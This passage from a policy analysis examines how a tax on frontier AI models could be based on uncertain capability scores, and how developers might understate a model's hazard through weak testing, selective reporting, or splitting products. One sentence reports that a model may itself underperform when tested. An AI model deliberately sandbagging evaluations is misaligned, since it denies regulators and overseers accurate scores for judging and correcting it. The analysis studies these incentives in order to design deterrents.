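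The measured horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes and fitted the curve again. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better, because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. A developer could therefore, in principle, lower its model's score by making the model more reliable on easy tasks. METR also found a mistake in its fitting method, and correcting it in March cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

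| Source of error | Effect on a 50% time horizon | Estimate by | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 in either direction | METR | more tasks, especially long ones |
| Shape of the curve | other reasonable curves give up to 35% less | METR | more tasks near the model's limit |
| Noise in human times | correction might give about 30% less (0 to 60%) | METR | more human attempts |
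| Failed human attempts left out | counting them gives 28 to 47% more | ErnestScribbler | counting them |
| Systematic error in human times, as large as the spread between people | a factor of 2.3 in either direction | ErnestScribbler | human testers of known skill |

The table has no row for elicitation because nobody has put a comparable number on its effect. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, which many software engineers use to run them, and credits those programs with much of the practical progress during 2025. Poor elicitation biases scores downward, and repeating a weak test narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias. This happens even when everyone is trying to get the best performance out of the model, and a developer facing a levy might not be trying to do so.

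### Tests that run out

A test stops being informative when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's suite had 19 tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, who works at METR, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. No task was longer than 30 hours. The model failed so few of the longest tasks that the upper limit of its ability was hard to estimate, which is why the interval extended to 66 hours. Cotra expected horizons of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 and thought colleagues might struggle to write tasks that could measure them.

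METR updated its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

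These tasks are difficult to mark. A computer can check whether a program works, but a person has to judge whether a research idea is good, and people disagree. Tasks that a computer can mark have a different weakness, because developers can also use them for reinforcement learning, as METR (2026) explains in a January note by Thomas Kwa on the limits of time horizons. Models therefore get a lot of practice at work that is easy to test, and their scores tend to overstate how well they would do on other work.

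Faulty questions can also keep the highest legitimate score on a test below 100%. *How good is Mythos?* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. OpenAI audited 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. A model that had not seen the answers should therefore score no more than about 83.6% on the whole set. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which suggests that it may have memorised some of the answers, though Anthropic says that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the model's gains.

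When tests can no longer measure a model's capabilities, evaluators can look at what the model does inside the company that built it. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

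### Whether the score measures the hazard

These are all errors in measuring how well a model performs on a test's own tasks. A larger error can arise when those tasks differ from the dangerous ones people are worried about.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a checklist that includes whether the tasks are representative, whether human time predicts how difficult a task is for an AI, and whether equal steps on the scale mean the same thing everywhere. They assume that the tasks are representative and test the other two points. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but hardly at all among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, whereas moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes far more. When they allowed for this, some of their estimates for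 models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, even though they used the same data. Frontier models are now well past that range, but human time could also predict difficulty poorly among longer tasks.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. According to Kwa's note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark-based horizons from ECI scores, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, so the true gap could be much smaller. Even if it were a tenth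 as large, it would still exceed the errors in the table.

Nobody has a comparable figure for biology or cyber attacks, and measurements there could be too high or too low. Testing a model on a practice network without defenders overstates the danger it poses to a well-run bank, while testing it with a novice who prompts badly understates the danger it poses when a skilled biologist uses it.

### Two verdicts on one model

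Anthropic put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend in general capability, using its own version of the ECI. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's score with Epoch AI's published code and put it about one month ahead, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rose to two months after a change to the set of benchmarks.

Anthropic's assessment and the review differ mainly on the trend. Anthropic drew its trend line through its own earlier models, while the review's line runs through models from all developers. They nearly agree on Mythos Preview's ability. Anthropic's score converts to 161 on Epoch's scale, and the review's two estimates are 160.35 and 161.5. The conversion is needed because the two versions of the index use different benchmarks and can give the same model different scores. Opus 4.6, for example, scores 155.2 on Epoch's version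 and about 152.5 on Anthropic's. If the law fixed one scale, a levy based on the score would have been almost the same for Mythos Preview under either assessment. A rule for models "more than three months ahead of the trend" would have covered it under Anthropic's assessment but probably not under the review's.

### Rankings and trends

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores, because the models face the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain too many easy ones, all the horizons come out too long together. For two models A and B:

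variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive, so the difference between the two models' estimates is less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest. This partly answers the objection in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although the second is obviously better. A test may still be able to rank two models whose intervals overlap. However, Kwa cautions that the intervals for comparisons are only "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

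The models' rankings are also reliable despite most doubts about the human times. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). If every human time were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would change by that factor and the order of the models would stay the same. A levy could therefore use the ability score instead of hours, though a threshold on that scale would be harder to explain to a legislature.

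The long-run trend is even more reliable. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, a 180-fold increase that is far larger than the errors can explain. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. Forecasts are much less certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four statistical models that explain METR's data equally well and give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts.

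The time-horizon intervals show roughly how far λ, the reliability of a score, falls among closely matched frontier models. Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. With an error of that size, λ is about 0.91 among models whose true horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings, as they might over several years, but only about 0.54 among close competitors with a standard deviation of one doubling. Horizons for earlier models typically had errors of a factor of two in either direction, which would give a λ of about 0.79 for the close competitors. The true values of λ are probably somewhat higher, because errors that all the models share do not lower it.

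## Turning an uncertain score into a tax bill

A tax bill has to be a definite sum, even though the hazard score behind it is uncertain. If a model's true score is 55 and the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured score could easily be 51 or 60. How much this error matters to the developer depends on the tax schedule.

Suppose a tier boundary adds $100 million to the bill of any model that scores 60 or more. The model should not pay this charge, but it sometimes will. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with Φ as its cumulative probability:

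chance of a wrong charge = 1 − Φ((60 − 55) ÷ 5) = 15.9%

The average overcharge is $15.9 million, and the standard deviation of the bill is about $37 million. A model with a true score of 65 should incur the charge but has a 15.9% chance of not incurring it.

A continuous schedule would charge $5 million for each point above 20, with no notch. The developer would then pay the correct bill of $175 million on average, with a standard deviation of $25 million, and a measured score of 60 would overcharge it by $25 million instead of $100 million. The average is correct only if the test has no bias and the true score is far from the 20-point floor. Model A from the earlier example has a true score of 20 and should owe nothing. But the test would put it above 20 half the time, with no refund when it scored below 20, so A would pay about $10 million on average.

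Tiers have an advantage for models far from a boundary. A model with a true score of 45 has about a 0.1% chance of being charged the $100 million by mistake, while on the continuous schedule its bill varies with measurement error as much as any other model's. But many models will be near a boundary. If the tax rose by $100 million every 20 points, which also averages $5 million a point, the test would put about 20% of models in the wrong tier, assuming their scores are evenly spread. Halving both the steps and the width of the tiers would make each mistake cheaper but raise that share to about 39%.

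Tiers would misprice harm even if the test were perfect, since the developers of models scoring 41 and 59 would pay the same tax. If harm rises by $5 million a point and each tier charges the right amount for its midpoint, this rounding alone produces errors with a standard deviation of $29 million, more than test error causes on the continuous schedule. Adding test error raises the standard deviation for tiers to $38 million. Jacobsen and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error, so tiers would cause about 2.3 times as much loss as the continuous schedule where developers respond to the bills they receive.

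A notch makes more sense if danger jumps at a particular score, for example where a model becomes able to finish a network attack without help. But nobody knows which score that is. If it could be anywhere between 50 and 70, expected harm rises gradually over the whole range, and the charge should too. Tiers are also easier to explain, and they suit duties that a developer either has or doesn't have, such as keeping a security team on call, but the tax doesn't need the same boundaries as the duties.

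*Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) argues that sliding scales are often feasible where tax law now uses sharp lines, and that they often serve tax law's aims better. A legislature that wanted to keep its tiers could replace the notch at 60 with a tax that rises steadily from zero at 55 to $100 million at 65. The model with a true score of 55 would then have a 2.3% chance of paying the full $100 million, although it would pay some tax about half the time.

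### Bunching below a notch

Developers would also change their models in response to a notch. Economists call the result bunching, where an unusually large number of taxpayers fall just on the lower-tax side of the threshold.

The best evidence about taxing measured performance comes from cars. The US Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars falls in steps, each time the fuel-economy rating reaches a half, for instance when it goes from 21.4 to 21.5 miles per gallon. The extra 0.1 miles per gallon there saves $800 in tax on average. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found more cars than expected just on the favourable side of these steps, and of similar steps in the mandatory fuel-economy labels. They concluded that carmakers had adjusted their ratings precisely enough to just qualify.

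This fine-tuning did more harm than good. Sallee and Slemrod calculate that the notches rewarded improvements at an average of $4,720 per mile per gallon, although the environmental benefit justified about $800. Carmakers therefore spent more on small improvements to cars near a notch than the improvements were worth, and had little reason to improve cars further away. The net social loss was five times as large as the gain that a smooth incentive at the right rate would have produced.

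A boundary between tax rates can also lead firms to create new products. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (2017) analyses how governments should draw such boundaries when producers can design around them. The more alike two goods are, the closer their tax rates should be. Otherwise firms may invent inferior goods, such as awkward motorcycles that do the job of a car, to get the lower rate. Under the levy, developers should therefore owe nearly the same tax on a model scoring 59 as on one scoring 61.

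AI hardware already has such products, because US export controls restrict chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply, but the government then disallowed it. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* describes the H20, L20 and L2, which followed, as the company's second round of compliant chips. IFP, a think tank, calls the H20 a downgraded chip designed specifically for the controls. Its speed on one standard measure is 296 trillion operations a second, about 15% of the H100's 1,979 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU*. An export ban is a harsher penalty than a tax, so the levy would probably not lead to such drastic redesigns.

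Nvidia could calculate a chip's performance rating from its design, and a developer facing a compute tax with a threshold at 10^26 FLOP could likewise stop training at 9.9×10^25. Hazard scores are harder to control this precisely. To keep the chance of crossing the notch at 60 to 5%, a developer would need a true score of about 52. A regulator would therefore probably see successive models score in the low 50s, rather than a spike at 59, while their general ability kept rising. It would probably also see few models in the 60s and some far above the line, from developers who had given up on the lower tier. A company might also sell a general model trained on little biology data and a separate, more heavily taxed version for laboratories.

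Some of this would be the levy working as intended, if the models were really less dangerous. But the notch concentrates the incentive near a score of 60. With a test error of 5 points, lowering the true score by one point saves an expected $8 million at 60 and $4.8 million at 55, but only about $0.1 million at 45 or 75. Under the continuous schedule, it saves $5 million at all four scores. Test noise spreads the notch's incentive out a little, but developers of the most dangerous models still have almost none.

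### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Instead of taxing the measured score itself, called the point estimate, a law could tax one end of its confidence interval. For a one-sided 95% bound:

bound = measured score ± 1.645 × standard deviation of the error

With an error of 5 points, the bound is 8.2 points from the measured score, which changes the bill by about $41 million. Doubling the error doubles this adjustment to about $82 million. The table shows the average bill for the model with a true score of 55, which should be billed $175 million.

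| Standard deviation of test error | Tax the lower bound | Tax the point estimate | Tax the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | $154m | $175m | $196m |
| 5 points | $134m | $175m | $216m |
| 10 points | $93m | $175m | $257m |

The lower bound protects a developer from paying tax on danger that the government can't demonstrate, but it also gives the developer a reason to make the test noisier. A developer who doubled the error, perhaps by restricting access so that testers finish fewer tasks, would save another $41 million without making the model any safer.

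Governments use this rule when they estimate a debt from a sample. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, reviews some of a provider's claims and uses them to estimate the total overpayment. CMS (2019), the agency that runs Medicare, tells contractors to demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval in most cases, and accepts that this is very likely less than the true amount. The Iowa Department of Health and Human Services' *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) gives a worked example for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. It subtracts a margin of 4.18 percentage points from an error rate of 15.00%, which reduces the demand on $1.7 million of payments from $255,000 to $183,940.

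Medicare can be this generous because its contractors choose the sample and a provider can't gain by hiding records. If the provider doesn't produce the records for a claim, CMS treats the claim as an overpayment. An AI developer has much more control over the quality of a test because it supplies the model, the access and often technical help.

The US tax authority puts the doubt on the other side when a company uses a sample to support a figure on its own tax return. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2011-42* (2011), the company must normally use whichever one-sided 95% limit benefits it least. It can use the point estimate if the margin of error is no more than 10% of the estimate, and a sliding scale covers margins between 10% and 15%. Adapted to a capability levy, the sliding scale would be:

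taxed score = measured score + ((relative margin − 0.10) ÷ 0.05) × (upper bound − measured score)

The model in the example has a margin of error of 8.2 points on a score of 55, or 15%, so its developer would pay almost the whole upper-bound bill. But the levy taxes only the 35 points above 20, and 8.2 is 23% of that, so the law would have to specify which percentage counts. To be taxed on the point estimate, the developer would need a margin of error of about 3.3 points if the law uses the full score, or 2.1 points if it uses only the taxed portion.

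The Multistate Tax Commission's *Statistical Sampling Procedures Document* (2023) gives the usual rule that doubling precision requires a sample four times as large, for example 1,600 items instead of 400. Either the Commission, which audits companies on behalf of US states, or the taxpayer can ask for a larger sample when the result is too imprecise. The levy could give both sides the same right, though the assessor would usually need to add new tasks, since rerunning the old ones adds little precision. Cutting the error from 5 points to 2.1 would take about 5.5 times as many tasks. The developer would have a reason to help pay for them if it were taxed at the upper bound, as would the government if the tax were based on the lower bound.

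Air-pollution rules show how an upper-bound approach can work. Most US power plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously, and they need permits for what they emit under several trading programmes. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with estimates that become less favourable to it as failures become longer or more frequent. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets out the steps for sulphur dioxide. If the monitor has been working at least 95% of the time, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours before and after it, and a longer gap with at least the 90th percentile of the last 720 good hours. If the monitor has been working between 90% and 95% of the time, the plant fills gaps of more than eight hours with at least the 95th percentile. Between 80% and 90%, it uses the highest reading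 from those 720 hours for every missing hour. Below 80%, it must report the maximum potential concentration.

The EPA (2021) reports that plants measured 99.4% of their data in 2015–2019, across 3,963 units and 181 million operating hours. It notes that plants have an incentive to keep gaps short to avoid over-reporting. The figures don't show how much that incentive contributed to the good record, since there is no comparison with plants that lacked it.

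A levy could similarly assign higher scores as developers withhold more access. If a developer refused to let testers fine-tune the model, for instance, the assessor would use a high percentile of the plausible scores. If the developer refused all testing, the score would be 100 and the bill $400 million. The assessor would have to guess more than a pollution regulator does, because a new model has no earlier readings and no physical maximum.

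However, charging every developer the upper bound goes too far, because much of the error comes from the test. A developer that cooperates fully can't do much about a shortage of good tasks, and in the example it would still pay $41 million too much. It would be fairer to tax the point estimate after a complete test and to apply the unfavourable assumptions only to gaps that the developer caused.

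If courts or legislators insist on giving developers the benefit of the doubt, they can at least limit it. The European Commission's *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024) explains that, under the EU's revised industrial emissions law, corrections to a plant's readings must not exceed the measurement uncertainty of the method. A levy could go further and subtract a fixed 5 points from every score. Each developer would then save the same $25 million however precise its test was, so it would gain nothing from making the test noisier.

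### Why the spread of possible bills matters

A very large company might not care much about random errors. It commits its training budget before the test, so that decision depends on the expected bill, which is correct if the tax uses the point estimate. Shareholders who own many companies can also absorb an unlucky result at one of them.

A smaller developer can't average out its luck in this way. Suppose it has $50 million to spare and its model has a true score of 55. The notch at 60 gives it a 15.9% chance of owing $100 million, for an average charge of $15.9 million. It could afford the average, but if it owes the full $100 million and can't borrow the difference, it must sell the company or close. If that would destroy $300 million of value, the expected loss is about $48 million, three times the average tax.

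Economists often approximate the cost of a risk to a cautious firm like this:

cost of risk ≈ ½ × risk aversion × variance of the bill

The variance under the notch is about 2.1 times that under the continuous schedule, so the cost of the risk is also about 2.1 times as high. This pushes small developers to be more cautious than the harm justifies, or to sell themselves to larger ones. ICD10monitor's *The Evolution of the Medicare Program Integrity Manual*, a trade publication's account sympathetic to providers, reports that extrapolated demands in Medicare are sometimes large enough to bankrupt a provider. Bankruptcy is a poor outcome for a corrective tax as well, because the government doesn't collect the full amount and, if the developer has already published the weights, the model remains in circulation.

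Paying the tax in instalments would help a firm that is short of cash but otherwise sound. It would not address the risk of a wrong score, which would take a better test or a tax that rises less steeply with the score.

### Several hazards, one bill

So far the model has had a single hazard score, but a real assessor would have separate results for biology, cyber attacks and automated AI research. The simplest way to combine them is to tax only the highest score. This avoids charging twice when one skill, such as programming, raises several scores. But a developer whose model scores 70 for biology could let the model's cyber score rise from 30 to 69 without paying more tax.

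Taking the maximum also tends to produce an overcharge, because random error is likely to have raised the highest of several scores. If a model's true score is 55 on all three hazards and the errors are independent, the highest measured score averages 59.2, which adds about $21 million to the continuous bill. With a notch at 60, the chance that at least one score crosses it is 40%, up from 15.9% for a single hazard. Both effects would be smaller if the tests shared some of their errors.

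A weighted sum is closer to the logic of a corrective tax:

levy = (rate for biology × biology score) + (rate for cyber × cyber score) + (rate for AI research × AI research score)

Each score here counts only the points above its own floor. Each rate should equal the harm from one more point of that hazard, so that a developer who reduces a hazard saves as much in tax as everyone else avoids in harm. Random errors partly cancel instead of accumulating in one direction. But a legislature now needs three rates instead of one, and it can't estimate them well. If it sets the cyber rate too low, developers will put too little effort into cyber safety. Setting equal rates doesn't solve this, because it relies on a guess that a point of each hazard is equally harmful.

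Adding a model's scores together also won't always measure its danger correctly. A model that knows a lot of biology and can also carry out long projects alone may be much more dangerous than its separate scores indicate. The formula could include an extra charge for high scores on both, but only if tests show that the combination matters. Otherwise, a simple sum with published rates that can be revised seems the better starting point.

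### Updates, moving thresholds and provisional bills

Models change after release, so a single test at launch would miss part of the hazard. If an update raises the score from 55 to 65, the developer should owe another $50 million. An annual levy could instead tax the average score over the year, weighting each version by the number of days it was available, so that developers would have no reason to hold an upgrade until the day after the annual test.

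Testing every minor update would be too expensive, so the law must define what triggers a new test. A set amount of additional training compute would be an easy trigger to verify, but it would miss capabilities gained from new tools, so the law should probably also require tests on a fixed schedule. The assessor should use the same tasks for the old and new versions so that errors common to both scores cancel out.

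The rules also have to prevent a developer from repeating the test until it gets a good result. A model with a true score of 65 has a 15.9% chance of scoring below 60 on a single test. If the developer can run four independent tests and keep the lowest score, the chance rises to 50%. On the continuous schedule, keeping the lowest of four saves the developer an average of $26 million. Averaging all valid tests of the same version, including the unfavorable ones, removes this advantage.

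If the levy always starts at 20 points, ordinary models will eventually owe it as the technology advances. That may be right, since becoming common doesn't make a capability harmless. If the levy instead applied only to models within 10 points of the highest-scoring one, last year's most dangerous model would become exempt as soon as a rival scored more than 10 points higher.

A better reason to move the threshold is that a model adds less danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere, or if defences have improved. Suppose a downloadable model with a score of 50 is already in wide use. A new hosted model with a score of 55 then adds perhaps 5 points of hazard rather than 35, and raising the threshold to 50 would cut its tax bill from $175 million to $25 million. But the developer of model C could exploit this by publishing weights with a score of 60, which would raise the threshold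 for everyone, including its own next model. The law would have to charge C's developer for the whole increase before giving anyone else the discount, and change the threshold only on dates announced in advance, so that developers could plan their training runs.

A provisional bill can deal with the delay between release and a thorough test. Suppose a quick test at launch has an error of 10 points and a fuller one a year later has an error of 5. At launch, the developer could pay on the lower bound, an average of $93 million for the model with a true score of 55. The final bill would use the point estimate from the fuller test. The developer would owe another $82 million on average, or get a refund if it had overpaid. Interest on both additional payments and refunds would stop either side from gaining by delay.

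This arrangement uses the lower bound to decide when the developer pays and the point estimate to decide how much, so a noisy first test postpones tax without cancelling it. The government would need a deposit or guarantee for the postponed tax, since a struggling company might fail within the year. It would also need a date after which the bill is final. Testers may discover three years later how to draw much more capability from an old model, and a developer that could still be taxed for that discovery would struggle to borrow or sell the business. Disputes over the final score would go to the appeal body.

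## Why developers would understate capability and what deters it

At a tax of $5 million per point, a developer that understates its model's hazard score by ten points saves $50 million and still sells the same model. Unintentional test errors can move a score either way, but a developer trying to save tax would only push it down.

The developer is well placed to understate a model's capability because it builds the model, knows better than anyone how to get good work out of it, and decides which version to test and when. A compute tax also gives developers a reason to underreport, but a cloud company often has its own record of the computing, while nobody keeps a second record of what a model can do.

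*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to get a desired outcome from people who know more than the rule-maker. The revelation principle, a standard theorem, states that if any rule can achieve the outcome, so can one under which each company reports what it privately knows about its model (its "type") and does best by reporting truthfully. A levy on whatever capability the developer chose to demonstrate would not meet this condition, because the developer could pay less by demonstrating less.

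### Ways to get a low score

The easiest way for a developer to understate a model's capability is to test it weakly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one automated test on which an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, more than doubled the performance of the standard one. A developer that never tried the better scaffold could report the lower result without making a false statement. Weak testing can also be unintentional. Anthropic's staff worked under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. A developer has little reason to allow more time for testing if better tests would raise its tax.

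In selective reporting, a developer runs good tests but withholds some of the results. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, or versions saved during training. Some did better in biology and others in cyber attacks or autonomous work, and the company counted the highest scores any of them achieved. A developer taxed on these scores would prefer to report the lowest.

A developer could also submit an early, weaker version of its model, though there can be good reasons to test one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that people who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Anthropic calls that snapshot representative, which an assessor could check by giving both versions the same harmless tasks.

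Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one set of weights sold as two products, with looser safeguards on Mythos for vetted customers. If the levy applied to products, the developer might offer only Fable for testing. A developer could also reduce its tax by splitting a model into separate parts. Suppose a planning model and a biology model each score 35 alone but 60 when they work together. The developer would owe $150 million if the assessor tested them separately and $200 million if it tested the combination that customers can use.

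OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model may itself underperform when tested.

### Why companies now rate their models cautiously

Without a levy, developers have reasons to present their models as powerful. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and in the next sentence called it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

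Companies have also put models in higher tiers without proof that they belonged there. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined that the model needed these safeguards but could not rule it out, and might remove them later. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though its *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI gave the same explanation for its rating of GPT-5.

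The practice continued in 2026. Anthropic has "conservatively treated" recent models as able to help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. A high rating can therefore delay a developer's work even without a tax.

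These companies still apply their own definitions. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 without a public definition of ASL-4, though the company had promised in 2023 to define that level by the time it reached ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's newer risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Caution is also easier once the safeguards exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 commits the company to writing the reports that a higher tier for AI research would require, partly to avoid difficult decisions about borderline models.

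### Whether a tax would end this caution

A tax could discourage developers from admitting that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed one, and that releasing such a model without extra safeguards would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected loss is $60 million, so it will pay $20 million for the safeguards. If admitting that it "cannot rule out" the threshold also brought a $100 million tax, caution would cost $120 million. That is more than the expected loss, so the developer would do better to insist that nobody had proved the model crossed the threshold.

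But the developer could still install the safeguards and keep quiet about the rating. It would then spend $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, as before. The tax would mainly discourage the public admission, which other companies and governments learn from. The tax could also weaken the safeguards if a company's internal rules require them only after a formal rating.

The law can reduce this problem by basing the tax on the assessor's finding and giving a company's own precautionary rating no effect on it. Companies already separate their capability judgments from their precautions to some extent. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher biological threshold, CB-2, but still restricted access to some of the model's biology research abilities. Under this rule the assessor would lose useful evidence, but companies would soon stop rating their models honestly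 if a higher rating raised their tax.

### Cars that did better in the laboratory

European car taxes show what happens when firms owe less for a better test result. Many governments based vehicle taxes on a car's official carbon dioxide emissions, and the EU limited each manufacturer's average emissions. Carmakers ran the test in a laboratory, where they could legally choose favourable conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, estimated that in 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test, and in 2017 they emitted 39% more.

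Official emissions fell over those years from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30%. With the gap added back, actual emissions fell from about 184 to 165 grams, only 10%. Governments could have corrected for a constant 8% gap by raising the tax rate, but the gap grew, so the official figures exaggerated the progress.

Volkswagen went further and broke the law. It fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University working for the ICCT measured emissions on the road and found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The first American ones were from the 2009 model year, so the company had escaped detection for about six years. The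 scandal cost it more than €30 billion.

The researchers needed only a car and portable equipment. Outsiders could test model C in much the same way because its weights are public. They could buy access to model B, but its safeguards would block tests of dangerous capability. Developers of hosted models would therefore have more opportunity to hide capability, unless the law gave testers access without the safeguards.

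### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulation is a closer precedent in one respect, because the banks produced the risk estimates themselves. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany implemented in 2007, large banks could use their own models to help set their capital requirements. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and banks usually prefer to hold less of it. The models estimated each borrower's chance of default within a year, and a bank had to hold more capital if the estimate was higher. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model for at least three years.

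Banks moved their loans to this system one portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared banks' estimates of the same firm's default risk in the same year. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not, which reduced the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%. They were also lower than the actual default rates, which would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

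The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They understated it most where they gained most from doing so, such as when they were short of capital. The bias was larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

The same pattern could appear under a capability levy. If the developers of the most dangerous models have the most tax to save and hide the most capability, the score will track risk less closely than its reliability, λ, implies, because λ accounts only for random error.

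Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing outright fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate of the loan's default risk did not change significantly. The bias was concentrated in new lending. Banks' estimates understated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Apparently, many defensible judgements can add up to a large understatement without leaving an incriminating memo.

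They conclude that simpler rules with less discretion might work better, which is a point in favour of a compute tax. But the simple rules before Basel II required the same capital for every loan in a broad category, so banks could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in it. A compute tax would likewise charge the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one of equal size. But nobody can check a hazard score against a record of catastrophes the way bank supervisors can compare estimates with actual defaults every year.

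### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer hides an amount of tax, T. The authority detects this with probability p and then collects the hidden tax plus a penalty of f times that amount:

expected cost of hiding = p × (1 + f) × T

Honesty costs T, so it is cheaper when:

p × (1 + f) > 1, or f > (1 ÷ p) − 1

If the chance of detection is 20%, f must be above 4, so a developer that evaded $50 million in tax would have to face a penalty of more than $200 million on top of the tax. Ordinary tax penalties are much lower. The US civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the underpayment, which would make honesty cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeded 57%.

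That chance depends on how much capability the developer hides. Suppose the assessor retests a model and accuses the developer of understatement if the new score exceeds the developer's by more than 10 points. Each test has an error of 5 points, so the difference between the two scores has an error of about 7.1 points. The table shows the smallest f that makes honesty cheaper than understatement.

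| Points hidden | Tax saved | Chance that a retest leads to an accusation | f needed if every model is retested | f needed if one in four is retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 8% | none | none |
| 5 | $25m | 24% | 3.2 | 15.7 |
| 10 | $50m | 50% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | $100m | 92% | 0.1 | 3.3 |

Small understatements are the hardest to deter because they look like test error. Raising f to 15.7 would be unfair, since 8% of retests would lead to an accusation against an honest developer. Even with f at 4 and the penalty based on the measured gap, an honest developer would pay an average of about $21 million in undeserved penalties per retest.

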